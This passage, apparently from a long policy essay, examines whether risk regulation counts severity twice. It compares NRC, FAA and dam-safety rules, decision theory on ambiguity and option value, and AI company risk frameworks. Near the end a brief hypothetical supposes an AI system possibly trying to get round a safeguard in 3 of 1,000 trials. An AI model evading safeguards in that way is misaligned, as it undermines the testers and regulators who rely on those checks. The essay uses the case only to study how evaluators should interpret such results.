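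The NRC says backup systems should be commensurate with both the frequency and the consequences of the events they guard against, taking uncertainty into account. Read literally, this doesn't count severity twice, because an accident ten times worse and ten times rarer would call for about the same protection. But there is no formula, so engineers could give extra weight to the consequences without anyone noticing.

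The limits themselves also allow for uncertainty. The NRC could have permitted larger increases in risk while still protecting the public adequately, but it chose a "prudent margin" because of uncertainties and because new safety issues keep emerging. Ferrante cites the gap between the health objectives and the working limits as a reason to be confident in using mean values. A regulator who kept this margin and also demanded high confidence because of the same uncertainties would count uncertainty twice, which is a different mistake from counting severity twice.

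### Aircraft

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies airliners. Under the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), manufacturers sort possible failures by their effects, and each class has a limit on its average probability per flight hour:

| Class | Typical effects | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Some discomfort, slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
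| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a small number of people other than the pilots | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

Once a failure could kill two people, further potential deaths don't lower the limit, so an airliner with 500 people on board has the same limit as one with 50.

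The figure of one in a billion comes from work on Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed roughly a tenth of them to aircraft systems. They therefore wanted system failures to cause fewer than one severe accident in 10 million hours. Later they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally between them, which gave each a limit of one in a billion hours. The limit is so low partly because it applies to each failure separately.

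Manufacturers compare a calculated probability with this limit. The FAA calls this probability an average, but it is averaged over flights, not over the possible values of the true risk. If engineers calculate one in a billion but there is a 1% chance that the true figure is one in a million, the mean risk is about eleven times the limit.

The FAA accepts that data on component failures are rarely precise. It asks manufacturers to allow for the uncertainty conservatively, but doesn't set a confidence level. It also treats its limits as approximate, so a calculated probability of 3 in a billion can pass as "on the order of" one in a billion.

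For hidden faults, though, the FAA uses the same arithmetic as the formula for mean risk. Suppose two failures together would bring down an aircraft, and the first could go unnoticed for many flights. If the chance that the first is present is 1 in 1,000, the chance of the second can be up to 1 in a million per flight hour. If the chance of the second is 1 in 100,000 per flight hour, the chance that the first is present can be up to 1 in 10,000. In both cases the product is limited to one in a billion per flight hour. This is the condition xq ≤ L, with a hidden fault in the aircraft in place of a flaw in the safety argument.

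### Does stricter software development count severity again?

Severity also determines how carefully manufacturers have to develop complex systems. The FAA refers manufacturers to two industry standards, ARP4754 for aircraft systems and DO-178 for software. Since the limit of one in a billion already reflects the severity of a crash, the extra objectives DO-178C sets for the most critical software look like a second penalty for the same severity.

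They would be a second penalty if manufacturers also had to show that software met the limit. By the earlier rule of about 3/L trials, showing this with 95% confidence would take 3 billion failure-free flight hours, or about 340,000 years on a single test rig. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible, and lets manufacturers use disciplined development to reduce errors instead. It says the probability figures apply only to hazards that are "statistically controllable".

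Certifiers therefore assess a random failure in a pump and a mistake in a computer program differently. Engineers can estimate how often the pump fails and compare that rate with the limit. They have no reliable failure rate for the program, so certifiers look at how carefully its developers specified, wrote and checked it. Severity determines how often the pump may fail and how rigorously the program must be developed, so it is counted once for each kind of failure.

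The rigour could still rise faster than the limits justify. Suppose that a serious mistake in a program would cause a failure once in 100,000 flight hours. The limits then imply these bars:

| Class of failure | Limit per flight hour | Confidence needed that there is no such mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | none |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 99% |
| Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion | 99.99% |

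The limits alone would therefore require something like the FAA's practice of demanding stricter development for worse failures. But the FAA doesn't say how much confidence each level of development should give, so nobody can tell from its guidance whether the 71 objectives at level A are too many or too few. Using rigour in place of measurement doesn't in itself count severity twice, but the amount of rigour could still be excessive.

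If engineers someday found a reliable way to calculate the mean risk from software, including the chance of mistakes, a certifier would then be counting severity twice by requiring that mean to be below one in a billion and also requiring stricter development because a crash would kill people.

The same question arises for hardware, because the FAA expects deeper analysis of worse failures. Engineers can often assess a major failure qualitatively or by comparing the system with a proven one. A catastrophic failure usually needs a detailed quantitative analysis, unless the system is simple or very similar to one with a good record. The limit for catastrophic failures is also 10,000 times lower than the limit for major ones. If q is 1 in 10,000 per hour for both classes when the analysis is unsound, the required confidence in the analysis rises from 90% to 99.999%, so the lower limit alone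 could explain the deeper analysis.

### The ban on single failures

The FAA also does not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophic one, however improbable the manufacturer calculates that single failure to be. The exceptions are narrow, and engineers can't use a probability calculation to show that a failure is too implausible to count.

Suppose a manufacturer calculates that one part will fail once in 100 billion flight hours. If that failure would be catastrophic, the aircraft fails the rule, even though the calculated risk is a hundred times below the limit. A design with two independent parts, each with a 1 in 30,000 chance of failing in an hour's flight, could pass. Its chance of losing both parts in that hour is about one in a billion, roughly a hundred times the calculated risk of the rejected design.

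The two-part design has much better evidence behind it. Showing a failure rate of 1 in 30,000 with 95% confidence takes about 90,000 hours without a failure, compared with 300 billion hours for the single part. Even large pooled records fall far short of 300 billion hours. The NRC's lecture cites reactor pump data covering about 60 million hours of operation.

This defence works only if the parts fail independently. If engineers can't show that a set of failures is independent, the FAA treats the set as a single failure. This keeps manufacturers from multiplying small probabilities together when one fire or software error could cause all the failures.

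The ban makes sense when nobody can check the tiny probability claimed for a part, but it applies even when the evidence for that probability is excellent. Severity then counts twice, because it lowers the limit and also triggers a ban that the evidence has made unnecessary. Such cases are probably rare, because few records could support a claim that small.

When an estimate is poor, the FAA tells manufacturers to build extra caution into the analysis or the design, or to show that the conclusion holds across the range of uncertainty. Experience with aircraft in service can later justify relaxing the precautions, for example by lengthening the intervals between checks. Even a calculated probability below one in a billion isn't enough if relevant experience suggests that the failure can happen.

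### Dams

The US Bureau of Reclamation owns 360 dams and dikes in the western United States whose failure could do serious harm. Under the Bureau of Reclamation's *Public Protection Guidelines* (2022), engineers plot each dam's yearly probability of failure against the number of people a failure would kill. The guideline on this chart has three segments:

| Deaths if the dam fails | Guideline on yearly probability of failure | Expected deaths a year at the guideline |
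|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 0.01 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 1 million | 0.1 |

The Bureau of Reclamation's limit line is flat up to 10 deaths, falls with a slope of −1 between 10 and 1,000, and is then flat again. Unlike the Dutch nuclear limit, it is never disaster-averse. Above 1,000 deaths, severity has no further effect on the limit because the Bureau thinks reducing such small probabilities brings diminishing returns. Without the second flat segment, dams with less than a one in a million chance of failing would compete for money with dams much more likely to fail.

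(Strictly speaking, this is not an F-N curve, because engineers plot the probability of each type of failure separately, along with a total for the dam. The US Army Corps of Engineers uses cumulative F-N curves.)

Engineers compare a best estimate with the guideline. The Bureau of Reclamation tells them to choose reasonable values with wide ranges and to avoid cautious assumptions. Many of the probabilities come from a team's judgement, and the bureau advises setting the mean to match the majority of individual estimates, with less weight on outliers.

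Ignoring an outlying estimate can leave out the possibility that matters most. Suppose nine engineers put a dam's yearly probability of failure at 1 in 100,000, and a tenth puts it at 1 in 1,000. The majority's estimate is a tenth of the 1 in 10,000 guideline for a dam whose failure could kill 10 people, but the average of all ten estimates is about 1.1 in 10,000, just above the guideline. Ignoring the outlier is sensible if the tenth engineer has misunderstood the question, but it could be a serious mistake if that engineer has noticed a real weakness in the foundations.

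### Studying the dam first

When confidence is low, the Bureau of Reclamation usually tries to learn more first. It defines confidence as how unlikely new information is to change the estimate in a way that matters. It can still have high confidence in an estimate that could be wrong by a factor of 100 if the whole range is below the guideline.

Suppose a dam's failure could kill 100 people, and the best estimate of its chance of failing is 1 in 200,000 a year. That is half the guideline, but the engineers think the true figure could be anywhere from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 5,000. A regulator who insisted on 95% confidence that the dam met the guideline might order the owner to drain the reservoir. The Bureau of Reclamation would be more likely to keep the dam in service while engineers sampled the ground or updated the flood and earthquake estimates.

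Low confidence in a risk estimate can lower a dam's priority. The Bureau of Reclamation has five priority levels, and the three most urgent typically involve moderate or high confidence. A dam with a fairly high estimated risk and low confidence would typically be at the fourth level. The bureau therefore asks for confidence before it does expensive work, whereas the standards of evidence considered so far require confidence before a system can operate.

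Studying an existing dam before deciding whether to rebuild it is reasonable when the dam supplies water and controls floods, since a study costs far less than rebuilding. But people downstream remain in danger during the study. Direct evidence that a failure is under way calls for immediate action. For other dams, the bureau can use interim measures such as closer monitoring or a lower water level.

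The Bureau of Reclamation is stricter about dams that it builds, modifies or takes over. Before taking over a dam, it normally wants reasonable confidence that the risk is below its guidelines. After a safety modification, its rule of thumb is that the mean estimated risk should be at most a tenth of the guideline level. This leaves a margin in case more people move in downstream or later flood estimates are higher. The factor of ten is the same for every death toll, so it does not count severity a second time.

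For construction work, the bureau sometimes builds caution into the estimate. It suggests that engineers may do better to plan for the 99th-percentile estimate of a 100-year flood than for the mean estimate of a 1,000-year flood. It reasons that construction risks are largely voluntary, since managers can change the timing and methods of the work.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates dams that other organisations own, also treats further study as a legitimate decision. FERC's *Risk-Informed Decision Making Guidelines* (2016) say that nobody should decide solely by where an estimate falls on a chart. For the person most at risk, FERC sets a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, and the case for reducing the risk *or defining it better* grows as the estimate rises above that limit. The need for evidence therefore depends on the estimated risk to one person, not on how many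 other people might die.

### A second adjustment for large dam failures

The Bureau of Reclamation also expects engineers to look for practicable ways to reduce or better understand a risk that is already below the guideline, and to do more of this as the potential death toll rises.

Between 10 and 1,000 deaths, this counts severity twice. Suppose two dams are exactly at the guideline, and one could kill 100 people and the other 1,000. Halving the probability of failure would save 0.0005 lives a year on average at either dam, because the guideline already adjusts for the number of deaths. If the work costs the same at both, the larger death toll is no additional reason to do it, unless the regulator is disaster-averse. The Bureau of Reclamation comes close to saying it is disaster-averse when it says that dams whose failure could cause extreme loss of life merit scrutiny "beyond the basic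 risk considerations".

The guideline stops falling above 1,000 deaths, so the same expectation of more effort counts severity only once there, making up for the additional deaths that the limit doesn't reflect. If a dam could kill 10,000 people and has a one-in-a-million chance of failing each year, halving that chance would save 0.005 lives a year, ten times as many as at the other two dams.

The table compares the main practices in the three fields:

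| Practice | Number compared with the limit | Does severity raise the standard of evidence? | If the estimate is poor | How often severity counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC limits on core damage and large releases | Mean | Only through the lower limit | Test other assumptions, extend the analysis or use a stricter limit | Once |
| NRC defence in depth | None | Backups should match frequency and consequences | Keep independent barriers | Cannot be classified, because nobody states how much risk it offsets |
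| FAA limits on random failures | Calculated probability with a conservative allowance | Yes, through deeper analysis | Add caution to the analysis or design | Once, if the analysis is no deeper than the lower limit requires |
| FAA rigour for software | None | Yes | Rigour replaces the estimate | Once, though the right amount of rigour is unknown |
| FAA ban on catastrophic single failures | None | Yes, since no calculated probability is enough | Add an independent backup | Twice if the evidence about the part is reliable, otherwise once |
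| Bureau of Reclamation guideline | Best estimate | No | Study the dam first | Once from 10 to 1,000 deaths, with no further effect above that |
| Bureau of Reclamation search for further improvements | None | Yes, through more study or more risk reduction | Further study can be one of the improvements | Twice from 10 to 1,000 deaths, once above that |

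## What reasons remain for demanding extra confidence about the worst harms?

Suppose a regulator already compares the risk limit, L, with a mean risk that includes doubt about the safety argument. The limit is already lower for harms that would kill more people, and it implies a required confidence of 1 − L/q in the safety argument. Anyone who wants to require more confidence than that for the worst harms needs a further reason.

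In *Environmental Regulatory Decision making under Uncertainty*, Stewart argues that uncertainty as such does not justify precaution, but that regulators should consider society's aversion to large harms and the value of learning more before a risky activity goes ahead. A regulator can express aversion to large harms, or disaster aversion, through the slope of the criterion line. The value of learning more is one of several arguments unrelated to the slope. Such an argument could support a standard of evidence that rises with the death toll, an extra requirement that is the same at every death toll, or just a more accurate estimate.

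### Waiting for better evidence

A regulator who refuses a system this year can approve it next year, but may have no way to undo an approval. For instance, once a developer publishes an AI model for anyone to download, nobody can recall the copies.

Economists call the value of keeping such a choice open quasi-option value. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains it with a forest that a government could turn into farmland. The value of the crops is known, but the value of the forest depends on species that nobody has studied yet. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis compares clearing the forest now with preserving it forever, but leaves out the option of preserving it for now, studying the species and then deciding.

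The same reasoning applies to the larger imaginary AI system. Suppose it would be useful for two years, and each year of use brings a benefit worth one life, as its limit implies. There is a 1% chance of a hidden flaw, which would cause 80 expected deaths a year. The mean is 0.8 expected deaths a year, so the system is within its limit of one. A year of research would show whether the flaw exists. The table gives the expected net benefit in lives:

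| Decision | Year 1 | Year 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now, with no way back | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Wait, and the research settles the question | 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Wait, and learn nothing | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Release now, and withdraw the system if the research finds a flaw | 0.2 | 0.99 | 1.19 |

If release is irreversible and the research will settle the question, the regulator should wait, even though the system meets its limit. In this example, waiting is better whenever the mean risk is above about half the limit. If the system would be useful for ten years instead of two, waiting is better above about 11% of the limit, because a year's delay is a small loss compared with the years of danger it might prevent.

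If the research would produce no new information, the delay only loses a year's benefit. The OECD makes the same point about ignorance that further information can't resolve. Hanemann (1985) noted in *Quasi-Option Value* that Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's original argument for waiting assumed that information arrives with time whether or not the development goes ahead. Safety evidence often comes from using the system instead. If engineers can find a flaw only by running the system, a ban postpones the discovery along with the danger, and a small, reversible release may be better.

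The table depends on whether the regulator can reverse the decision, not on whether the harm is reversible, because deaths are always irreversible and the risk limit already accounts for them.

The case for waiting also doesn't depend on severity. If the flaw in the smaller sister system would also cause 80 expected deaths a year, every number in the table is the same, and so is the case for waiting. A disaster that ended a society would be different in one respect, because nobody could learn from it and change course afterwards. But the regulator can include that additional loss in the harm when setting the limit.

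The prospect of learning more can even favour less caution now. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, modelled a product that may turn out to be toxic, with damage that depends on total consumption over time. If scientists will know more next year, people can consume freely today and cut back later if the news is bad. But people who plan to respond to the news will take on more risk later, and may want to consume less today to prepare for it.

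Which effect wins depends on people's attitudes to risk. In the model, better science justifies more caution now only if "prudence", the tendency to save more when the future becomes riskier, is more than twice as strong as risk aversion. For a common family of utility functions with relative risk aversion γ, prudence is proportional to γ + 1, so the condition is

γ + 1 > 2γ, or γ < 1.

Economists often assume that γ is 1 or more. Gollier and colleagues themselves call their conditions quite restrictive, though plausible.

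Delay can also cause harm that nobody can reverse. The OECD points out that a government can't recover money it has spent on cutting emissions, but it can't undo warming either. How much uncertainty matters also varies. A study of Costa Rican forests that the OECD describes found that uncertainty justified more conservation, but mattered much less than getting the ordinary valuation right.

A regulator could therefore have good reason to hold back a system that meets its risk limit while a promising study is under way, but that reason lasts only until the study finishes or stalls.

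### Known and unknown odds

Many people are more cautious when they don't know the odds. Daniel Ellsberg described the standard example in 1961. *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) uses a version with 120 balls in an urn. Forty are black, and the other 80 are red or yellow in an unknown proportion. Offered $10 for correctly guessing the colour of a ball drawn from it, many people would rather bet on black than on red, but they also prefer betting on "red or yellow" to betting on "black or yellow".

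Both times they pick the bet with known odds, which are 1/3 for black and 2/3 for "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both choices, because preferring black to red implies that black is more likely, while preferring "red or yellow" to "black or yellow" implies that red is more likely.

This preference for known odds is called ambiguity aversion. It conflicts with Nichols and Zeckhauser's advice to base decisions on the mean risk, because a mean doesn't show how well anyone knows the odds.

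Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, showed how to measure the preference separately from beliefs. The decision-maker lists the possible probability models, gives each a weight μ for how likely it is to be right, and works out the expected utility U under each. A function φ then gives extra weight to the bad results, and the decision-maker averages:

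V = μ₁φ(U₁) + μ₂φ(U₂) + …

If φ is a straight line, the decision-maker cares only about the overall mean. The more φ curves, the closer the decision-maker comes to judging an option by its worst model alone. In an earlier draft, Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002) gave the example of a manager whose experts disagree about a venture's chance of success. Two managers might place the same trust in each expert, and so have the same μ, but still decide differently because one is more averse to ambiguity.

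For the AI system, a simple choice of φ squares the expected deaths under each possible value of r before averaging. (The disaster-averse score used earlier squared the actual deaths in each outcome instead.) Refusing the system loses B lives a year. Approving it causes qS expected deaths a year if the safety argument is unsound, where S is the death toll, and practically none if it is sound. The regulator should approve if

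x(qS)² ≤ B².

Since B = LS, this is the same as x ≤ (L/q)², and the bar is

C = 1 − (L/q)².

| Risk if the argument fails (q) | Bar from mean risk | Bar with ambiguity aversion |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times the limit | 90% | 99% |
| 100 times the limit | 99% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 times the limit | 99.9% | 99.9999% |

Ambiguity aversion therefore justifies asking for more confidence than the limit on mean risk requires. Ambiguity aversion also makes the bar rise faster if q stays the same while the limit falls. But the death toll cancels out of the formula, just as it did for mean risk. In the original example, q is ten times the limit for both AI systems, so the bar is 99% for both.

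A different φ would change the confidence required but would still treat the two systems alike, because each has a 99% chance of causing 0.01 expected deaths a year and a 1% chance of causing ten. A regulator who required 99% confidence in the smaller system and 99.9% in the larger one couldn't justify the difference by ambiguity aversion.

The regulator would also have to say how strong its aversion to ambiguity is. Borgonovo and colleagues show that when a standard lies between the levels implied by the mean and the worst case, the same risk is acceptable up to some degree of ambiguity aversion and unacceptable beyond it. If q is ten times the limit and the doubt is 0.5%, a regulator who squares the expected deaths should approve the system and one who cubes them should refuse it, and no experiment on the system could settle which of them is right.

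### Does ambiguity aversion lead people to refuse information?

Al-Najjar and Weinstein think that people who make Ellsberg's choices should reconsider them, because the same preferences can make it attractive to avoid evidence.

Suppose someone has bet on "red or yellow", which wins with probability 2/3. The organiser offers to tell them whether the ball is yellow and, if it isn't, to let them choose again between red and black. If they learn that the ball isn't yellow, the chance that it is black lies between 1/3 and 1, and the chance that it is red lies between 0 and 2/3. A person who goes by the worst case would then choose black. Accepting the offer therefore turns the original bet into a bet on "black or yellow", which could have a probability of winning as low as 1/3. Someone who foresees this would pay not to hear the answer. A regulator that reasons the same way might turn down a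 free safety test for fear of how it would react to the result.

Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that the person in this example refuses the offer only because accepting it means losing control of their later choice. If they could commit to staying with red, hearing the answer could do no harm, because they could always ignore it. A regulator can often make such a commitment by publishing, before a test, what it will do after each possible result.

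Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, questions the example's assumption that the person expects to learn whether the ball is yellow and nothing else. In Hill's version, an investor waiting for the results of a drug trial might expect the company to publish everything, only whether the drug performed badly, or nothing, and will make different plans depending on which of these seem possible. Hill proves that an investor who plans in this way turns down information only if accepting it would mean losing other information they had expected, so the information they refuse is not really free.

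In *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, Nehring (2009) agrees with the critics about ambiguity aversion, but thinks that people who don't know the odds can reasonably look for robust options rather than avoid ambiguity. For an AI developer, one such option might be a backup safeguard that keeps q low.

Siniscalchi and Hill make a good case that ambiguity aversion need not be irrational. That doesn't mean that a regulator should adopt it on the public's behalf. Viscusi, Huber and Bell (2019), in *Responsible Precautions for Uncertain Environmental Risks*, asked 2,797 Americans what they would pay to remove any risk from plastic water bottles made with the chemical BPA:

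| Belief about the risk | Average willingness to pay per year |
|---|---|
| It affects me | $205 |
| Not sure | $174 |
| It does not affect me | $60 |

People who weren't sure whether they were at risk offered nearly as much as people who thought they were. The average offer across all groups was $159. At $10 million per life saved, that amount would make sense if BPA killed about 5,200 Americans a year, slightly more than died from all work injuries in 2017. Viscusi and colleagues found no sign of a risk close to that size, and warn that policies based on such reactions would divert money from reducing larger, better-known hazards. In a similar survey about traces of medicines in drinking water, people offered less after press coverage of the subject increased.

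The surveys didn't give respondents a probability, so some of them may simply have thought the risk was high. If that belief was mistaken, a regulator should correct it rather than build it into a standard of evidence.

### Developers and the lowest estimate

Al-Najjar and Weinstein attribute the choices people make in Ellsberg's urn problem to a habit from ordinary life. A person who offers a bet with unknown odds may know more than the person taking it, or may have rigged it, so suspicion is sensible. They argue that people remain suspicious even when nobody has rigged the urn.

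Licensing a new technology is more like the rigged bet, because the developer chooses which tests to run and may not submit every result. Gollier and Treich point out in *Precautionary principle* that interested parties can exploit missing evidence. They also warn that governments can misuse precaution for protectionism, so some people who call a risk high will have interests of their own.

Even a small freedom to choose which test results to report can matter. Suppose a dangerous system has a 5% chance of passing an unreliable test. A developer who can repeat the test 20 times and report the best result has a 64% chance of getting a pass. Quiggin (2004), in *The precautionary principle and the theory of choice under uncertainty*, describes the same problem in statistics, where researchers who search through enough data can find "significant" results in pure noise.

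When someone compares several uncertain estimates and picks the option that looks best, that option's estimate is likely to be too favourable, even if everyone involved is honest. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006.

Suppose ten designs all have a true risk of one in a million a year. Analysts estimate each one separately, and are as likely to guess too high as too low. If 1 estimate in 20 is more than ten times too low, the lowest of the ten estimates will typically be about 1 in 8 million, or about 1 in 66 million if 1 in 20 is more than a hundred times too low. A regulator who approves every design with an estimate below some limit also selects for underestimates.

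Smith and Winkler propose correcting each estimate by combining it with what analysts would have expected from similar systems. Suppose the true risk of similar systems is typically 1 in 10,000, and varies around that figure as widely as the estimates vary around the truth. The corrected estimate is then halfway between 1 in 10,000 and the original estimate on a logarithmic scale, so 1 in 100 million becomes 1 in 1 million.

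To meet a limit after this correction, a developer needs a much lower estimate before it:

| Risk limit (L) | Original estimate needed | Limit ÷ original estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million | 10 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 100 |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 billion | 1,000 |

When the safety margin grows tenfold because deaths do, the regulator is only correcting the estimate, though an outsider might suspect it of counting severity twice. The correction grows because an estimate far below what similar systems would suggest is more likely to be a mistake. If systems that could kill ten times as many people were typically ten times less likely to do so, the margin would stay at 10. If the analysts have already made the correction when calculating mean risk, adding a margin would correct the same error twice.

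(The halfway point is a median. The mean is higher by the same factor in every row, so using it would require lower original estimates without changing the pattern.)

Severity can also affect the developer's incentives. Suppose a developer is worth $10 billion, has no insurance and would owe $10 million for each death. It could pay for 1,000 deaths, and any further deaths would cost it nothing. Compare two of its systems, each exactly at its limit on the same slope −1 line:

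| Possible deaths | Risk limit (L) | Expected deaths a year | Expected damages a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | $10 million |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 | $10,000 |

The public bears the same expected harm from both systems, but the developer has a thousand times less to lose from the larger one, so it has much less financial reason to look for hidden flaws there. This is a good argument for scrutinising claims about the worst disasters more closely, for example by paying independent testers or requiring insurance. It also gives the regulator a reason to assign a higher x to a developer's unverified claims, but raising C as well would count the same suspicion twice.

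### What the model leaves out

Quiggin's main argument is about honest errors. Every formal model of a decision omits something. Quiggin's "incompleteness hypothesis" holds that these omissions usually make estimates too optimistic, and that the error is larger when people understand the problem less well.

Quiggin works through a series of increasingly general models and argues that each is too optimistic by the standards of the next. In the simplest, a planner predicts the outcome from the most likely value of each quantity. This ignores the unlikely values, and for many projects the bad surprises are larger than the good ones. It also ignores that several things can go wrong together and make each other worse. A planner who uses full probability distributions avoids these errors but can still leave out a kind of event that nobody thought of.

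Nuclear power is the main example. A 1974 study led by Norman Rasmussen for American regulators traced the possible sequences of failures in a reactor and put the frequency of a core meltdown at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down. The study had covered that general kind of accident, but not the chain of problems, including operator mistakes, that made this one worse. The economist William Nordhaus then used the overall accident record, instead of a model, to estimate the frequency of accidents that kill at least one person. His estimate was about 2,000 per million reactor-years, roughly sixty times the Rasmussen study's 32. The record was still short, so his figure was also very uncertain, but the difference is large enough to take seriously.

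Omissions can make a risk estimate too high as well as too low. The correction to the collider argument reduced the estimated risk, and a reactor model might leave out the ways operators would improvise to prevent a disaster. Quiggin accepts that surprises can be pleasant and claims only that unpleasant ones are more common. That seems plausible for accidents, since designers plan for a system to work and tend to overlook the ways it could fail.

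In this argument, the size of the error depends on how well people understand a hazard, not on how many people it could kill. Engineers may know more about a large dam on a river with a century of flood records than about a new chemical process that could kill ten workers. Larger disasters are rarer and so leave less evidence, which makes severity a rough indicator of how little people know about a hazard. But a regulator who can judge that directly doesn't need to infer it from severity.

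If earlier models of a technology gave frequencies 60 times too low, analysts can multiply the next model's estimate by 60. To justify a factor that grows with the death toll, they would need evidence that models do worse on larger accidents. Nordhaus's comparison doesn't provide that evidence because it groups together all accidents with at least one death.

Quiggin would reply that the corrected model is also incomplete, so some precaution has to come from outside any model. Engineers designing something critical calculate the best trade-off between cost and risk, then add a margin based on experience and rules of thumb. Quiggin thinks this supports placing the burden of proof on whoever proposes a poorly understood innovation.

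Quiggin rejects raising that burden to proof "beyond reasonable doubt", because only a very pessimistic decision rule, such as judging every option by its worst possible outcome, would support it. This counts against requiring 99.9% confidence merely because it sounds safe, but not against requiring it when that figure follows from L and q.

The burden also needn't fall on whatever is new. Drivers and power companies might see restrictions on fossil fuels as the new thing, but a doubling of carbon dioxide is new for the climate. Quiggin thinks precaution should apply to the emissions, because people understand their consequences less well than those of cutting them. If refusing an AI system would leave people dependent on some other poorly understood technology, the regulator should be equally sceptical of the estimates for both.

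### Who should weigh the cost of a mistake?

The philosopher Richard Rudner gave the argument from inductive risk its best-known form in 1953. Rudner held that scientists must themselves consider how bad a mistake would be, because accepting hypotheses is part of their work. For example, it should take stronger evidence to conclude that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than to conclude that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

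Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists can report how probable a hypothesis is instead of accepting or rejecting it, and the people who act on it can judge how bad a mistake would be. He added that one hypothesis may matter for many decisions. A mistake would be worse in some of them than in others, so no single strength of evidence would suit them all.

The two original AI systems show how much can depend on this. In both cases the safety team is 99% sure that the safeguards work. Suppose the team follows Rudner inside the risk assessment, and decides that it needs 99.9% confidence before it may assume that the safeguards of the larger system work, but only 99% for the smaller one:

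| | System that could kill 100,000 | System that could kill 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk limit | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Does the team accept that the safeguards work? | Yes | No |
| Risk it then reports | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Reported risk ÷ limit | 0.01 | 10 |
| Mean risk ÷ limit | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The team reports one system's risk to the regulator as a hundredth of its limit and the other's as ten times its limit, although their mean risks are the same fraction of their limits. Severity has affected both the larger system's limit and its reported risk. Under Jeffrey's division of labour, the team would report the 1% doubt and both possible risks for each system. The regulator would then calculate the mean risk, compare it with a limit that already accounts for the number of deaths, and reach the same decision on both systems.

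Rudner was still right that the evidence needed for a decision depends on how serious a mistake would be. For these systems, weighing a wrong approval against a wrong refusal gave a threshold of 90%, which the limit on mean risk already imposes. The mistake is to apply Rudner's rule twice, first in the laboratory and then in the regulator's office. Borgonovo and colleagues describe a similar division of labour, in which experts rank the options on technical grounds and leave the final judgement to someone else.

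Rudner had foreseen Jeffrey's reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 99% accepts the hypothesis that 99% is the right figure, and must again decide whether the evidence for it is good enough. Jeffrey could answer that a person can be 99% confident without first accepting a theory about their own confidence. But values can still affect how scientists arrive at the number.

Suppose an AI system does something odd in 3 of 1,000 trials. Some reviewers think it was trying to get round a safeguard, and others think it made a harmless error, so the observed rate of dangerous behaviour is either 0.3% or zero. A reviewer who worries more about missing a danger than about raising a false alarm will tend to choose 0.3%. The team can report both readings with a probability for each, but it can't do this for every small choice in a long assessment.

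The team also has to decide when to stop testing, which does depend on how much harm a mistake would do. But testing is no more valuable for the system with the larger potential death toll. If a test could show for certain whether the flaw exists, the regulator would refuse a flawed system and save a net nine lives a year. The flaw has a 1% chance of existing, so the test would save an expected 0.09 lives a year for either system.

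Value judgments can therefore influence a risk estimate without counting severity twice. A team could be just as wary of missing a danger in a system that might kill 100,000 people as in one that might kill a million. It would count severity again if it treated the three odd trials as harmless errors in the first system but as attempts to evade a safeguard in the second. A regulator could guard against this by having reviewers classify the trials without knowing which system they came from.

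## Do current AI rules and company frameworks count severity twice?

Checking whether an AI rule counts severity twice requires knowing how its limit, safety margin and standard of evidence change with the possible harm, and which number the company or regulator compares with the limit. Aviation and nuclear regulators publish enough figures for outsiders to check at least some of their rules this way, but AI companies and their regulators mostly don't.

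### One threshold, three adjustments

Koessler and colleagues' early proposal for limits on AI risk includes severity three times: in thresholds that pair a likelihood with a severity, in a larger margin for more severe harms, and in the steeper slope that they note some regulators use.

Formally, this is one adjustment, because all three steps lower the same threshold. A company that worries more about wrongly approving a system than about wrongly refusing one sets its threshold lower, then compares its risk estimate with the result, so the margin is not a separate standard of evidence. But the company can still count the same deaths more than once when it sets that single threshold.

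Koessler and colleagues list three trade-offs in setting the threshold: how to weigh harms against benefits, how far to consider the cost of safety measures, and how to balance wrong approvals against wrong refusals when the estimates are uncertain. Settling the first gives a limit equal to the benefit divided by the harm. That limit also settles much of the third, since weighing the two kinds of mistake gives the same bar, 1 − L/q. A company that lowers its threshold again because a wrong approval would kill more people therefore counts those people twice. It does not count them twice if it lowers the threshold because its estimates for large disasters are less reliable. The proposal justifies having a margin by uncertainty, but makes the margin's size depend on the harm.

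Their example of a larger margin for deaths than for injuries shows how this can distort a limit. Suppose a regulator considers a death 100 times as bad as an injury. It therefore allows a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of an event that injures 1,000 people, but only a 1 in 100,000 chance of one that kills 1,000. It then applies a margin of 2 to injuries and 10 to deaths, which lowers the limits to 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 1 million. The regulator now treats a death as 500 times as bad as an injury without having decided to.

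Less reliable estimates for deaths could justify the difference. But Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators might start with deaths because they are easier to measure than harms such as disinformation or social disruption. This suggests that the most serious harm won't always have the least reliable estimate, although deaths can be easy to count and still hard to predict.

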